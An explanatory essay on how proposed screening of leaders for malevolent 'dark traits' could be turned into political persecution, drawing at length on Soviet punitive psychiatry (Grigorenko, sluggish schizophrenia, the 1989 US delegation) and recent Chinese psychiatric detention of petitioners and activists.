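# How measures against malevolent people can become tools of political persecution

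## What anti-malevolence measures are and how they could be abused

An anti-malevolence measure is any test, rule, power or technical safeguard meant to keep malevolent people away from political power or dangerous technology. Examples would include a compulsory psychological examination for presidential candidates, a law that lets police restrict people they consider fanatics, and a filter that shuts certain users out of an AI system. Psychologists have argued for years over whether to screen leaders for psychopathy. Since 2020 some researchers who study risks to the long-term future have taken up the idea, partly because they fear what a cruel ruler could do with advanced AI.

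Governments have long called their opponents mad, criminal or extremist, and Soviet authorities used such labels to confine dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. Any measure that takes power from people of bad character gives some power to those who judge character, and they may use it against their political enemies.

### Malevolence and the dark traits

*What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or to fail to value, the well-being of others. The definition includes people who are indifferent to others' suffering as well as people who want it. It describes a disposition, so someone can be malevolent in this sense without ever having broken a law.

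Psychologists usually study malevolence in terms of "dark traits". *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), the essay that started much of the current discussion, uses the four traits of the "dark tetrad". Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth. Narcissism involves an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt and antisocial behaviour. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

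People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Moshagen and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a single disposition underlies this overlap, much as psychologists use a general factor of intelligence to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They called it the dark factor of personality, or D. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* reproduces their definition, which is a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. Utility includes money, success and feelings such as power or pleasure, and the benefit may be purely subjective, as when someone enjoys feeling superior. The justifying beliefs can be any that the person finds suitable, which in politics could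 include almost any creed.

Researchers still dispute what D is. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, a paper about a game-based workplace test, reports a rival view that low scores on ordinary personality dimensions better explain the common core. The proposed dimensions are Honesty-Humility, from the six-factor HEXACO model, and Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five". If this view is right, a high D score marks the far end of something everyone has to some degree, and the term "malevolent" exaggerates it.

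The concept of psychopathy has its own problem, because it combines two traits that can occur separately. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* distinguishes meanness (deficient empathy, exploitativeness, cruelty) from disinhibition (poor impulse control, little planning), and treats only meanness as a dark quality in itself. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a widely used 20-item scale, measures both. One group of items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because the former has the self-control to stay out of prison and get promoted. The people whom clinicians diagnose as psychopaths, often after a crime, therefore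 don't represent the leaders one would want to stop very well.

There is also no natural line between malevolent people and everyone else. Althaus and Baumann treat dark traits as a continuum and note that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's small mishap. They reserve the word "malevolent" for people with at least some highly elevated dark traits, so somebody has to decide how elevated a trait must be to count.

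### What the proposals would do

Althaus and Baumann base their case for acting on history and on a forecast. They observe that Hitler, Mao and Stalin all showed marked dark traits and that each had a direct part in some of the worst atrocities on record. They then imagine Stalin with technology that does not yet exist. If he had commanded a loyal AI system as capable as any human, and had escaped death by copying his mind into a computer, his rule might never have ended. They class such an outcome as an existential risk, because it would close off any better future, and also as an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, because nobody would remain to restrain a sadistic ruler. Less extreme dangers also support the case for acting. A reckless head of an AI project might ignore warning signs, and a leader who makes threats easily might turn a dispute into a catastrophe.

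They concede that the evidence tying malevolent leaders to broader dangers such as war and the decay of institutions is "fairly weak". They also allow that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered far more to history than individual personalities, and that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They reply that very many people already work against dangerous ideologies, and that personality seems to make a difference even within one ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm. This is a fair reason to study the subject, but it would be a weak ground for barring a named individual from office, because it concerns averages and a handful of extreme cases.

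The most developed proposal is a test that the person being examined cannot cheat. Questionnaires and interviews fail because a clever malevolent person will lie. Former colleagues could rate the person instead, though he may have charmed or bribed them. Investigators could also look into his past. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure, or an absence of distress, when he watches someone in pain, but the technique would first have to be developed using known examples, and those available are mostly diagnosed psychopaths. The nearest existing practice is a top-secret security clearance, which can involve interviews with former spouses and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph.

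They want both the test and strong norms against letting highly malevolent people lead, even when ruthlessness would benefit the country or company. They hope that with both in place, the test could act as an "objective arbiter of good intentions".

Some methods for making AI systems behave well depend on human feedback, and the people who give it might shape a very powerful system. Althaus and Baumann would therefore screen those people for malevolence. They would also screen the first people whose brains scientists copy into computers, if that ever becomes possible. They discuss genetic selection against dark traits too, but with many more reservations.

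*Psychopathy screening for public leadership* (Boddy, 2016) reopens the question of whether candidates for public office should have to be screened for psychopathy. Boddy argues that psychopathic leaders make an excellent first impression and then do disastrous damage, so normal selection will tend to miss them. He suggests that screening might help keep governments out of illegal wars and crimes against humanity, and might prevent corporate collapses such as Enron's. The article is conceptual, drawing on research into workplace bullying and on historical examples, and does not test a screening programme. The example of illegal wars also shows how quickly the subject becomes partisan, since a leader's supporters and opponents often disagree about whether a given war was illegal.

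Taylor (2021), in *The Problem of Pathocracy*, goes further and proposes that every government employ psychologists to assess potential leaders and determine whether they are suited to power. The psychologists would collect ratings from former supervisors and co-workers, and might interview a candidate's childhood friends and early teachers. Taylor admits that he has no clear strategy for doing this and mainly wants to start a debate. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from malevolent actors*, raises the idea of making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies. It says it knows of very little work on the subject.

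Such measures face opposition even in hiring, where the stakes are lower than in politics. *Human resources and employment screening for psychopathy* accepts that toxic leaders do real harm but argues that screening job applicants may breach anti-discrimination law and basic principles of justice. The objection is stronger for elections, where a ban also takes a choice away from voters.

### The warning in the 2020 essay

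In a short passage on misuse, Althaus and Baumann warn that governments "might falsely brand political opponents as psychopaths". The only other thing they say there about deliberate political abuse is that people can misuse any technology. They name no historical case and propose no safeguard. They then discuss the unfairness of judging people by traits they cannot change, the chance that tests for malevolence would encourage personality testing in general, and measurement error, which would condemn some harmless people and clear some dangerous ones. Later, in discussing genetics, they add a darker scenario in which a regime breeds out rebelliousness under the name of "antisocial tendencies". They still consider the work on tests promising.

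Such brevity is understandable in a wide survey of a new subject. The essay notes that people are too eager to see their political opponents as malevolent and too ready to overlook the misdeeds of their own side, and it argues for an objective test on those grounds. But the people who would write the test, administer it and interpret the results have the same biases, which is a reason to worry about abuse more than the essay does.

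### The five steps of any measure

Whatever form a measure takes, somebody has to do five things:

1. Define the trait, including the point on the scale at which it becomes disqualifying.
2. Detect it, by questionnaire, interviews, records, brain scan or software.
3. Certify the finding, so that a score or an opinion becomes an official statement about a person.
4. Act on it, by removing the person from a ballot or a job, restricting their movements or cutting off their access to a technology.
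5. Review the decision, with the power to reverse it.

The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides who gets the label and what follows from it. Capture occurs when one faction gains control of the gatekeeper and turns the measure on its rivals. The proposals are most technically ambitious about detection. Under Taylor's proposal, psychologists would both detect the trait and certify the result, and he describes no way to appeal their decisions.

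In an invented case, a republic passes a law that bars from the presidency anyone with "a severe and lasting disregard for the welfare of others". Marta Lind, an opposition mayor, registers as a candidate. Three psychologists appointed by the interior minister read her file and interview nine of her former staff. Seven speak well of her, but two call her ruthless and mention a hospital she closed to balance the city's budget. The panel finds against her by two votes to one, and the electoral commission strikes her name from the ballot. She appeals, but the election is in six weeks and the court cannot hear her case for four months.

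Every step is legal, and a newspaper reader could not tell from the outcome whether Lind is dangerous or unlucky. She has a right to a review, but it comes too late to help her.

### Abuse, error and drift

The minister may have chosen psychologists who would give him the answer he wanted. This would be deliberate abuse, in which the gatekeeper knows the label is false or doesn't care. A manipulation-proof test in Althaus and Baumann's sense offers little protection, because it stops the candidate from cheating but not the examiner. The minister can still pick the panel, adjust the threshold or misreport the score. He can also borrow the essay's argument that the most dangerous people hide their nature well and may display a character completely different from their real one. That may be true, but an accuser can use it to explain away any evidence in Lind's defence. Her seven favourable witnesses,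 for example, would prove nothing, since a skilled manipulator would have them too.

Suppose instead that the panel is independent and conscientious but wrong. Lind lost sleep over closing the hospital, and the two hostile witnesses had lost their jobs. She is then a false positive, someone the test flags for a trait she doesn't have. The same panel may pass a malevolent candidate who interviews well. Both errors can happen without bad faith, and when the trait is rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more people who lack it than people who have it.

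The law could also drift into abuse gradually. It might work as its sponsors hoped for the first two elections. Parliament might then extend it to judges, on the grounds that they matter too, and later to head teachers and newspaper editors. A new guideline might list "persistent hostility to public institutions" as a sign of disregard for others. Each change would have a plausible reason, and nobody need have planned the result. Althaus and Baumann anticipate one form of drift, the spread of personality testing. The description of who should be excluded can also be vague from the start. *Corporate Psychopaths*, another article by Boddy, calls it probably imperative to deny leadership positions to certain "ruthless, unethical and psychopathic people". Psychologists have scales for psychopathy, but political rivals routinely call each other "ruthless" and "unethical".

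The concern has also widened from cruel personalities to dangerous beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism by absolute moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. These criteria reasonably describe the movements behind many of the worst atrocities since 1800. But screening individuals for these traits would require examining what they believe, and a government that faces an angry opposition will easily find certainty and tribalism in it.

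Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Better psychology would reduce honest mistakes but do almost nothing about a minister who appoints his friends. An independent panel guards against the minister but cannot stop a parliament that keeps adding professions to the list. The failures also make each other worse. Because honest examiners sometimes make mistakes, a dishonest one can pass off a false finding as a mistake, and each extension of the law gives him more people to target.

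## How Soviet psychiatry turned dissent into a diagnosis

From about 1960 until the late 1980s, Soviet authorities used official diagnoses to confine political dissenters in psychiatric hospitals. This is usually called political abuse of psychiatry, which means using diagnosis, detention or treatment to punish or silence people for their views, without medical need. The authorities wanted to silence critics, not screen leaders for malevolence, but their system had all five steps that a screening law would need: psychiatrists defined a disorder, looked for it and certified it, courts acted on the certificate, and medical commissions reviewed the result.

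Under Stalin, a psychiatric ward was sometimes a refuge from the labour camps. The Dutch campaigner Robert van Voren, in *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011), dates the systematic confinement of dissidents to the late 1950s and early 1960s. He quotes a 1959 speech in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that people who called for opposition to communism were clearly not in a normal mental state. The State Department official Charles Fairbanks described a more practical motive at a US congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (1984). He argued that Stalin's successors wanted to appear to hold no political prisoners, and that a hospital order let them avoid an embarrassing trial.

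### From arrest to ward

Pyotr Grigorenko was a decorated major-general who headed a department at a Moscow military academy. In 1961 he called at a party conference for a return to Leninist principles, and his superiors demoted him and sent him to the Far East. Chronicle of Current Events' *General Grigorenko and his Friends* (1970), drawn from an underground bulletin of the Soviet human-rights movement, describes what followed. The KGB, the security police, arrested him in February 1964. Psychiatrists declared him insane, and he came out of a prison psychiatric hospital fifteen months later. Meanwhile the authorities had reduced him to the ranks and expelled him from the party. The bulletin's editors considered this contradictory, since a man too ill to answer for his actions in court should not have to answer for them to the party either.

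He found work as a porter and took up the cause of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland. In May 1969 a caller told him, falsely, that a trial of Tatar activists was about to start in Tashkent. He flew there at once, and the police arrested him with his return ticket in his pocket.

His case then followed a common route, which Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* described in 1990. It began with a political charge, usually "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" (article 70 of the Russian criminal code) or slandering the Soviet state (article 190-1). Grigorenko faced the Uzbek equivalent of the slander article. Investigators prepared a criminal case and a psychiatric one at the same time, asking witnesses whether he had given them documents containing "deliberate fabrications" and whether they had noticed any signs of mental derangement.

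The first psychiatric commission, in Tashkent, found Grigorenko sane. According to van Voren, officials then hastily flew him to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute of Forensic Psychiatry, the country's leading centre for examining people accused of crimes, declared him mentally ill. Its psychiatrists concluded that he had a paranoid disorder of personality which gave him a passion for reform and made him repeatedly endanger himself. They therefore considered him not responsible for his actions, and too ill to attend his trial or testify in his own defence.

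Two official commissions had reached opposite conclusions about the same man, and the higher-ranking one prevailed. Van Voren quotes an unpublished manuscript by two Soviet psychiatrists that describes an informal ranking of institutions, with the research institutes at the top and district clinics at the bottom. A lower institution had to accept a higher one's diagnosis, so an honest examiner in the provinces could reach the right conclusion without helping the patient.

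A court then ordered confinement, usually without seeing the accused. In 1989, visiting American psychiatrists and lawyers asked patients about their trials. All but one of those who answered had been absent, and only one had ever met a defence lawyer. In the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Abuse of Psychiatry for Political Repression in the Soviet Union* (1972), the Soviet mathematician Alexander Yesenin-Volpin, whom the authorities confined five times, described another advantage for the prosecution. Slander normally requires intent, but once psychiatrists had found a defendant not responsible, the court ignored his intentions and only had to establish that his statements were false.

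A court could send a dissident to a special psychiatric hospital, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs ran much like a prison. Yesenin-Volpin described cells of two to fifteen people, with lights left on all night and political prisoners held alongside murderers and rapists. Staff gave patients neuroleptics, antipsychotic drugs that can cause severe distress in people who are not psychotic. They also injected sulfazine, which caused a fever that could leave a person helpless for up to three days. Former inmates said that staff used it to punish breaches of discipline. Psychiatrists could also treat protest as a symptom. They recorded a "disturbed sense of orientation" in the dissident Vladimir Borisov because he took the hospital for a concentration camp and the doctors for sadists.

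By law, a commission had to re-examine each patient every six months. The American visitors found that these reviews usually lasted less than ten minutes and involved no independent decision. Yesenin-Volpin testified that to get a favourable result, a patient usually had to admit that his confinement had been correct and his views wrong, and promise to conform in future. The law set no limit on the length of treatment, so a patient who refused could be held for life. Outside pressure sometimes worked better. After 95 scientists, most of them mathematicians, signed a letter on Yesenin-Volpin's behalf in 1968, the authorities moved him to a better hospital and released him within two months.

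Grigorenko left hospital in 1974, after five years in custody. Other former patients had trouble finding work and were listed on a psychiatric register that the police could consult.

### Schizophrenia without psychosis

The diagnosis most closely linked with these cases was "sluggish schizophrenia". Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years, developed it with his Moscow school. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* contrasts Snezhnevsky, who extended schizophrenia to mild and hidden forms, with Western psychiatrists, who in the 1960s and 1970s were limiting it to the most severe ones. In his account, a person with the sluggish type might never show obvious psychosis and could live almost normally. The symptoms might resemble a neurosis or take a paranoid form, in which the patient overestimated his importance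 and had grand ideas about reforming society. Psychiatrists could therefore list "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" as symptoms.

A second doctor can check for hallucinations and severely disordered speech regardless of the patient's politics. A psychiatrist who diagnoses illness without such signs has to rely on what a person believes and how stubbornly he acts on it. In a country with one permitted ideology, wanting to change the system looked strange, especially if the person persisted after punishment. Normal behaviour could not rule out the diagnosis. In 1987 the Soviet official Marat Vartanyan told a newspaper that such a patient might be healthy, and cleverer than the person talking to him, until someone mentioned his favourite topic.

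Grigorenko's formal diagnosis was a paranoid disorder of personality, so the problem went beyond one label. But his examiners reasoned similarly, treating his wish for reform as part of the illness.

Independent evidence suggests that Moscow psychiatrists used the term schizophrenia very broadly. In a World Health Organization study published in 1973, a computer program reclassified cases from several countries and moved Moscow's schizophrenia cases into non-psychotic categories far more often than those from any other country. Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran later read 64 articles on schizophrenia published in the main Soviet psychiatric journal in 1978 and 1983. They concluded that many of the conditions described would probably count elsewhere as depression, anxiety or personality disorders. This evidence comes from general psychiatry, where politics had little to do with most diagnoses.

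The concept was also older than its political use. *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies* traces Moscow research on mild schizophrenia back to 1924. *By any Other Name …*, a study of Snezhnevsky's model, considers it unlikely that he built it to declare healthy people ill. If the courts and the medical profession had been independent of the state, the model would have been one more disputed way of classifying mental illness. A test of character can likewise be used for persecution even if the people who drafted it had no such purpose.

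### What outside examiners found

Grigorenko travelled to New York in 1977, and the Soviet government revoked his citizenship while he was there. He asked the American psychiatrist Walter Reich for a second opinion. Time's *Diagnosis* reported that he wanted to clear his name and to cause enough outcry that nobody would confine him again. Reich worked with Alan Stone of Harvard and Lawrence Kolb of Columbia, and published their findings in 1979. Grigorenko had first agreed to let them publish the result, although a finding of illness would have harmed him. They interviewed him at length through an interpreter and recorded everything, and Russian speakers checked the translation. Specialists gave him neurological and psychological tests, and a separate research group assessed him against standard diagnostic criteria.

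The examiners found no mental illness in Grigorenko, and no sign in his history of even a mild one. He had some arterial disease and had suffered a small stroke, but neither had affected his thinking. The examiners recognised him in the Soviet reports, but thought the Soviet psychiatrists had mistaken ordinary traits for signs of disease. Grigorenko told them he had founded an illegal group in the 1960s, knowing the police would soon discover it, because he hoped to stir other people's consciences. He said the Soviet psychiatrists had taken this as their main evidence of illness, because he had done something he knew to be futile.

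The examination was thorough, but it concerned one famous man, and the examiners knew who he was and what was at stake. A larger test came in February 1989, when the Soviet government, seeking better relations with the West, admitted a US delegation of 26 psychiatrists, lawyers and other specialists. Psychiatric News' *Historic Visit Documented Abuses, Led to Psychiatric System Reform* (2010) describes how the delegation worked. Amnesty International, the State Department and other bodies supplied names of people whose confinement looked political. The list contained 33 hospital patients and 12 people released in the previous two years. Three teams, each with a Russian-speaking psychiatrist, interviewed patients on video in neutral places, without interference from Soviet officials. They saw records, took urine samples and spoke to relatives where they could. They also visited four hospitals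 that they had named only a week before arriving, according to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*.

Soviet hospitals discharged 17 of the 33 patients before or during the visit. Darrel Regier, who designed the assessments, called this "the most miraculous recovery from mental illness ever visited upon a country". Among those still in hospital, the Americans found that nine had severe psychosis and five or six had no mental disorder (published accounts differ slightly). Nine of the 12 released patients showed no sign of past or present disorder, and the other three had mild symptoms that would not normally justify compulsory treatment in the West.

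Roughly half of the 27 people examined had no disorder. The delegation had deliberately sought out suspicious cases, so this result does not show that half of all Soviet patients were sane dissidents. Some of the suspicions were also wrong. Human Rights Watch notes that most of the severely ill patients came from the State Department's list, which contained unverified names. The delegation concluded that political abuse had been systematic in the past, but could neither prove nor rule out that the abuse was continuing.

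Its report called the underlying problem "hyperdiagnosis", meaning that doctors stretched diagnostic categories to cover normal behaviour. Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* gives two examples of what Soviet doctors recorded as signs of psychopathy. One was "unitary activity", a strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform. The other was "failure to adapt to society", which they applied to a man who could not live in society without getting arrested, so his arrests helped establish the illness that justified confining him.

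After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko examined 60 former victims for a study she later published with N. Alkina. She compared their mental state with their original diagnoses and concluded that the hospitals had held them for non-medical reasons. An examination in the mid-1990s is weak evidence of someone's mental state twenty years earlier, and she knew that her subjects were presumed to be victims. The study is more valuable for what she learned about her own profession. Former colleagues and even friends had signed the diagnoses, and she realised that she could have written them herself.

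### How many people the system confined

No complete count of the victims exists. Published figures run from a few hundred to many thousands, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 300 | Known political prisoners in psychiatric detention at any one time, for many years before 1986 | Human Rights Watch |
| 340 | Victims with an entry in a biographical dictionary of 1990 | van Voren |
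| 370 | People charged under articles 70 and 190-1 whom the Serbsky's political department examined, 1961 to 1996 | van Voren |
| Over 1,000 | Named victims in a campaign group's archive, with several details recorded for each | van Voren |
| Thousands | Estimate of all dissenters in hospital for political reasons | van Voren |

The first figure leaves out everyone who had already been released. The Serbsky figure may include people whom the institute's doctors found sane, and it omits dissidents who were charged with ordinary crimes such as hooliganism or examined at other institutions. The archive holds only names that the dissident movement managed to send abroad. Van Voren's estimate of thousands is plausible given these gaps, but nobody has a list that would confirm it.

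At a meeting with the East German security service in 1976, the KGB reported 124 arrests for slandering the state or anti-Soviet propaganda in 1973 and 89 in 1974, and said that half of those arrested were mentally ill. Unless mental illness was extraordinarily common among Soviet dissidents, diagnosis had become a standard way of disposing of such cases.

Van Voren describes a "grey zone" of people who were not dissidents but were confined after complaining about a minor official, quarrelling with local authorities or behaving oddly. He thinks there were many more of them than dissidents, though they were usually confined for less time. Human Rights Watch also reports that people were confined because their bosses or spouses wanted to be rid of them. Once officials could remove a troublesome person with a doctor's signature, they used that power for purposes that had little to do with protecting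 the state.

### Did the psychiatrists believe their diagnoses?

Some Soviet psychiatrists clearly knew they were making diagnoses for political reasons. Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute said on Polish television in 2001 that the KGB had expected certain things of him and his colleagues, "and we knew what they expected". In Tomsk in 1971, a hospital director told his staff to prepare for a large intake on 4 to 7 November, around the anniversary of the revolution. Before the patients had arrived, he said that they would be suffering from "paranoid schizophrenia" and that the hospital must take them all.

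The Soviet psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined 17 people whom the authorities had confined or might confine, and noticed that time in hospital tended to match the maximum prison sentence for the charge. People accused of slandering the state stayed about three years, and people accused of anti-Soviet agitation stayed seven or more. Hospital stays for genuine illnesses would not match the criminal code so closely, though 17 cases is a small sample. Koryagin also said in *Koryagin, Suspicious of Glasnost, Recounts Ongoing Soviet Abuses* (Psychiatric Times, 1988) that the dissidents did not meet even Snezhnevsky's own criteria for sluggish schizophrenia. If he was right, a broad definition alone cannot explain the diagnoses.

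The American delegation found healthy people who had entered hospital in 1987 or 1988, and the simplest explanation is that their doctors thought them ill, according to *Glasnost in Psychiatry*, a 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. By 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good publicity abroad, and a psychiatrist who knowingly locked up a healthy dissident was risking his career. Open dissent had been dangerous and seemingly hopeless for decades, so ordinary citizens, KGB officers and psychiatrists all wondered whether any sane person would attempt it. Psychiatrists who doubted a dissident's sanity could find support for their doubts in a respectable diagnosis.

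This argument assumes that cynical confinement had become too risky by then, but local officials did not always think so. The newspaper Izvestiya reported in 1989 that a district party secretary wanted a villager, Yury Sobolev, out of the way before an election meeting. The secretary called the police, a police official called a psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist agreed to issue an admission order. Some doctors may also have kept patients in hospital because discharging them would have exposed an earlier false diagnosis.

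Korotenko's experience is better evidence of sincerity, since she had no reason to invent an account that implicated her own training. Van Voren believes that a core group knew very well what it was doing, while many other psychiatrists probably did not realise that they were behaving unethically. The evidence fits his view. He adds that belief was convenient, because a doctor who accepted the diagnosis did not have to ask himself why he kept silent when the patient had spoken out. With such a motive, even the doctors themselves probably found it hard to tell whether they were lying or believed the diagnosis.

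The two explanations point to different dangers for anyone who wants honest people to screen leaders. If the examiners lied, a better definition would not have stopped them. William Carpenter, a member of the American delegation, thought they could have abused any diagnostic manual, including the American one. Protection would have to depend on who appoints the examiners, whether an outsider can overrule them and whether they are punished for lying. If the examiners believed their diagnoses, recruiting sincere people would not have helped, because they would still have applied a bad definition. A panel of decent psychologists could misjudge a combative politician in the same way if their training had taught them that combativeness shows a lack of concern for others. The panel would need criteria that do not depend on a person's politics, and second opinions from people with different training.

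The Soviet system seems to have combined both dangers. A few compliant people at the top controlled the definitions and the most important examinations, and ordinary doctors could do the rest in good faith.

### Exposure and the World Psychiatric Association

Proof reached the West in 1971, when the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out official psychiatric reports on Grigorenko and five others, which let foreign psychiatrists read the reasoning behind the diagnoses. He went to prison for it before his deportation in 1976, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry* (2016). Also in 1971, the physicist Andrei Sakharov and three other scientists asked a world psychiatric congress in Mexico City to open an inquiry, as The New York Review of Books reported. The World Psychiatric Association, the international federation of national psychiatric societies,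 did not condemn the Soviet practice until 1977.

The Soviet authorities severely punished psychiatrists who objected. Koryagin belonged to a small unofficial commission that investigated cases of abuse, and the authorities imprisoned all its members. His opinions gave dissidents some defence against a finding of insanity, and he published his results in the British medical journal The Lancet. He served six years of a fourteen-year sentence of camp and exile. Semyon Gluzman, a psychiatrist from Kiev, was also imprisoned and exiled for speaking out.

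In January 1983 the official Soviet society left the World Psychiatric Association, complaining of a "slanderous campaign", rather than face likely expulsion at that year's congress in Vienna. Western psychiatrists had disagreed about expulsion. Reich, who had cleared Grigorenko, opposed it because the association let Western psychiatrists confront their Soviet colleagues. After the withdrawal, he saw no reason for those colleagues to listen to criticism.

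The Soviet society applied to return in 1989. The American delegation did not publish its report until July, when many national societies had already decided how to vote. At the congress in Athens that October, Gluzman debated the official Soviet delegation, whose psychiatrists denied any political abuse. Western doctors then told Yury Reshetov, the Foreign Ministry official who was in effect leading the delegation, that it must admit the abuse or stay out. The delegation's statement then conceded that "previous political conditions created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred", including for political reasons, but named nobody responsible. Members voted 291 to 45, with 19 abstentions, to readmit the society on condition that inspectors visit within a year and that members consider suspension if political abuse continued. Koryagin resigned his membership in protest. Van Voren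 thought the conditions were weak and largely ignored, but Melvin Sabshin, a former medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, considered the episode a victory for ethics.

The official Soviet psychiatric society set up a commission to prevent the use of psychiatry for non-medical purposes. The commission reported to the society's board, and in 1990 Human Rights Watch still could not find out who sat on the commission. Dissident doctors and former patients had founded an Independent Psychiatric Association in Moscow, which examined people who wanted a second opinion. Health officials helped some of its expelled members form a rival group under the same name, and the state gave the rival legal status but refused it to the original.

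## Political psychiatry outside the Soviet Union and in Russia today

Communist China borrowed from the Soviet Union the idea that opposing the party is a sign of illness. *Drugged and Detained* (Mou and Gardner, 2022), a report for the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, describes how officials diagnosed political targets as insane and committed them to prison hospitals in the decades after 1949. In 1988 the Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police, set up its own network of psychiatric hospitals for offenders it considered criminally insane. It called them Ankang ("peace and health"). The ministry built fewer than 30, which are now called compulsory treatment facilities. The one in Beijing has 800 psychiatric beds and 1,000 for drug rehabilitation.

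All the staff of these hospitals, including doctors and nurses, belong to the police, according to a British Medical Journal report summarised by the bioethics site BioEdge. Until 2013 the police could also send people there for any length of time without a court's approval. The police therefore arrested suspects, certified them as ill, held them and decided when they could leave. Soviet investigators at least needed a signature from the Serbsky Institute and a judge's order.

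### The 2013 Mental Health Law

The Chinese government acknowledged the problem and passed a Mental Health Law, in force since 2013, partly to stop it. The law requires hospital admission to be voluntary unless a patient has a severe mental disorder and has harmed himself or someone else, or is in danger of doing so. A registered psychiatrist must examine the patient face to face, and hospitals are legally liable if they violate patients' rights. A parallel change to criminal procedure requires a court hearing before the police can commit a suspect for compulsory treatment, and limits such treatment to people who have acted violently and may do so again.

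These sensible rules separate the police who accuse from the doctor who certifies and the judge who decides, but they have gaps. The law sets no limit on how long the police may hold a supposedly violent person under "temporary protective measures" while he waits for the court. Relatives, employers and the police can ask a hospital to assess someone, and the law sets no diagnostic standards.

Mostly, though, the police have ignored the rules. In two thirds of the 102 cases for which Mou and Gardner had this information, the hospital carried out no psychiatric evaluation before admission. None of the 99 people in their data reported a judicial review. Lü Qianrong, an activist from Anhui province, said doctors told him in 2018 that their tests had found no mental illness, but that the police had ordered them to admit him and had to approve his release. He spent nine weeks in hospital. When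 police took Luo Guilian to a hospital in 2016 for trying to complain to the authorities in Beijing, they made her husband approve the admission by threatening to confiscate his land.

The police also had little need of their own hospitals. Only four of the 144 hospitalisations that Mou and Gardner recorded took place in an Ankang. The rest were in ordinary psychiatric wards and in welfare or veterans' hospitals, where the doctors are not police officers and could in principle have refused.

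When doctors refuse, the police can look for another opinion. In the BBC's *'I had anti-government views so they treated me for schizophrenia'* (2025), a man called Mr Li describes his confinement in 2023 after he protested against the local police. The hospital's doctors told him he wasn't ill. The police then arranged for an outside psychiatrist, who diagnosed bipolar disorder, and the hospital held him for 45 days. Grigorenko's first examination, in Tashkent, was also favourable and failed to protect him in much the same way.

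Psychiatric hospitals are convenient for the police because other ways to detain someone are either brief or laborious. Administrative detention lasts at most 15 days, and a longer sentence requires evidence, a prosecutor's approval and a trial. In 2019 police detained Deng Fuquan, a deaf former soldier who was seeking a disability pension, for 37 days, the maximum before a formal arrest. They then moved him to a mental health centre because they did not want him free during several upcoming politically sensitive events. Psychiatric wards also accept old or injured people whom detention centres turn away. Police took Chen Bixiang, a woman now in her eighties, to a military hospital's psychiatric ward after a detention centre rejected her, and she stayed there for four months.

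### How many cases, and how systematic?

Mou and Gardner took most of their data from interviews that a Chinese organisation, Civil Rights and Livelihood Watch, had posted online. They counted 99 people whom hospitals held for political reasons between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 80 were petitioners, 14 were activists and five were neither. Petitioners are people who use an old official channel for complaints against local authorities, typically over land, pensions or police inaction, and many are poor and from the countryside. Almost a third of the 99 were hospitalised more than once, and about nine spent around ten years or more in hospital.

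The BBC confirmed 59 cases of people admitted to hospital on mental health grounds after protesting or challenging the authorities. Its journalists spoke to each person or to relatives, or worked from court documents. They also phoned doctors at four hospitals with an invented story about a relative who had posted anti-government comments. Four of the five doctors they asked said the police did send in patients, and one said his department had a type of admission called "troublemakers".

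Neither number can be used to estimate a national total. Both depend on victims who were able and willing to talk, and Mou and Gardner suggest that the fall in recorded cases after 2018 may only mean that documenting them had become more dangerous. The two sets may also overlap, since both include the activists Song Zaimin and Jie Lijian. "Confirmed" here means only that the hospitalisation happened and followed a protest, not that an independent psychiatrist found the person healthy. Mou and Gardner say they cannot judge anyone's mental health, though nothing they collected pointed to severe illness or violence.

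That gap matters less when hospital records give the reason for admission. The notes on Song's fifth admission, in 2024, record that he was talking a lot and incoherently, and "criticising the Communist Party. Therefore, he was sent to our hospital". Thomas Schulze, president-elect of the World Psychiatric Association, read the notes for the BBC and said that nobody should be admitted against their will on such grounds.

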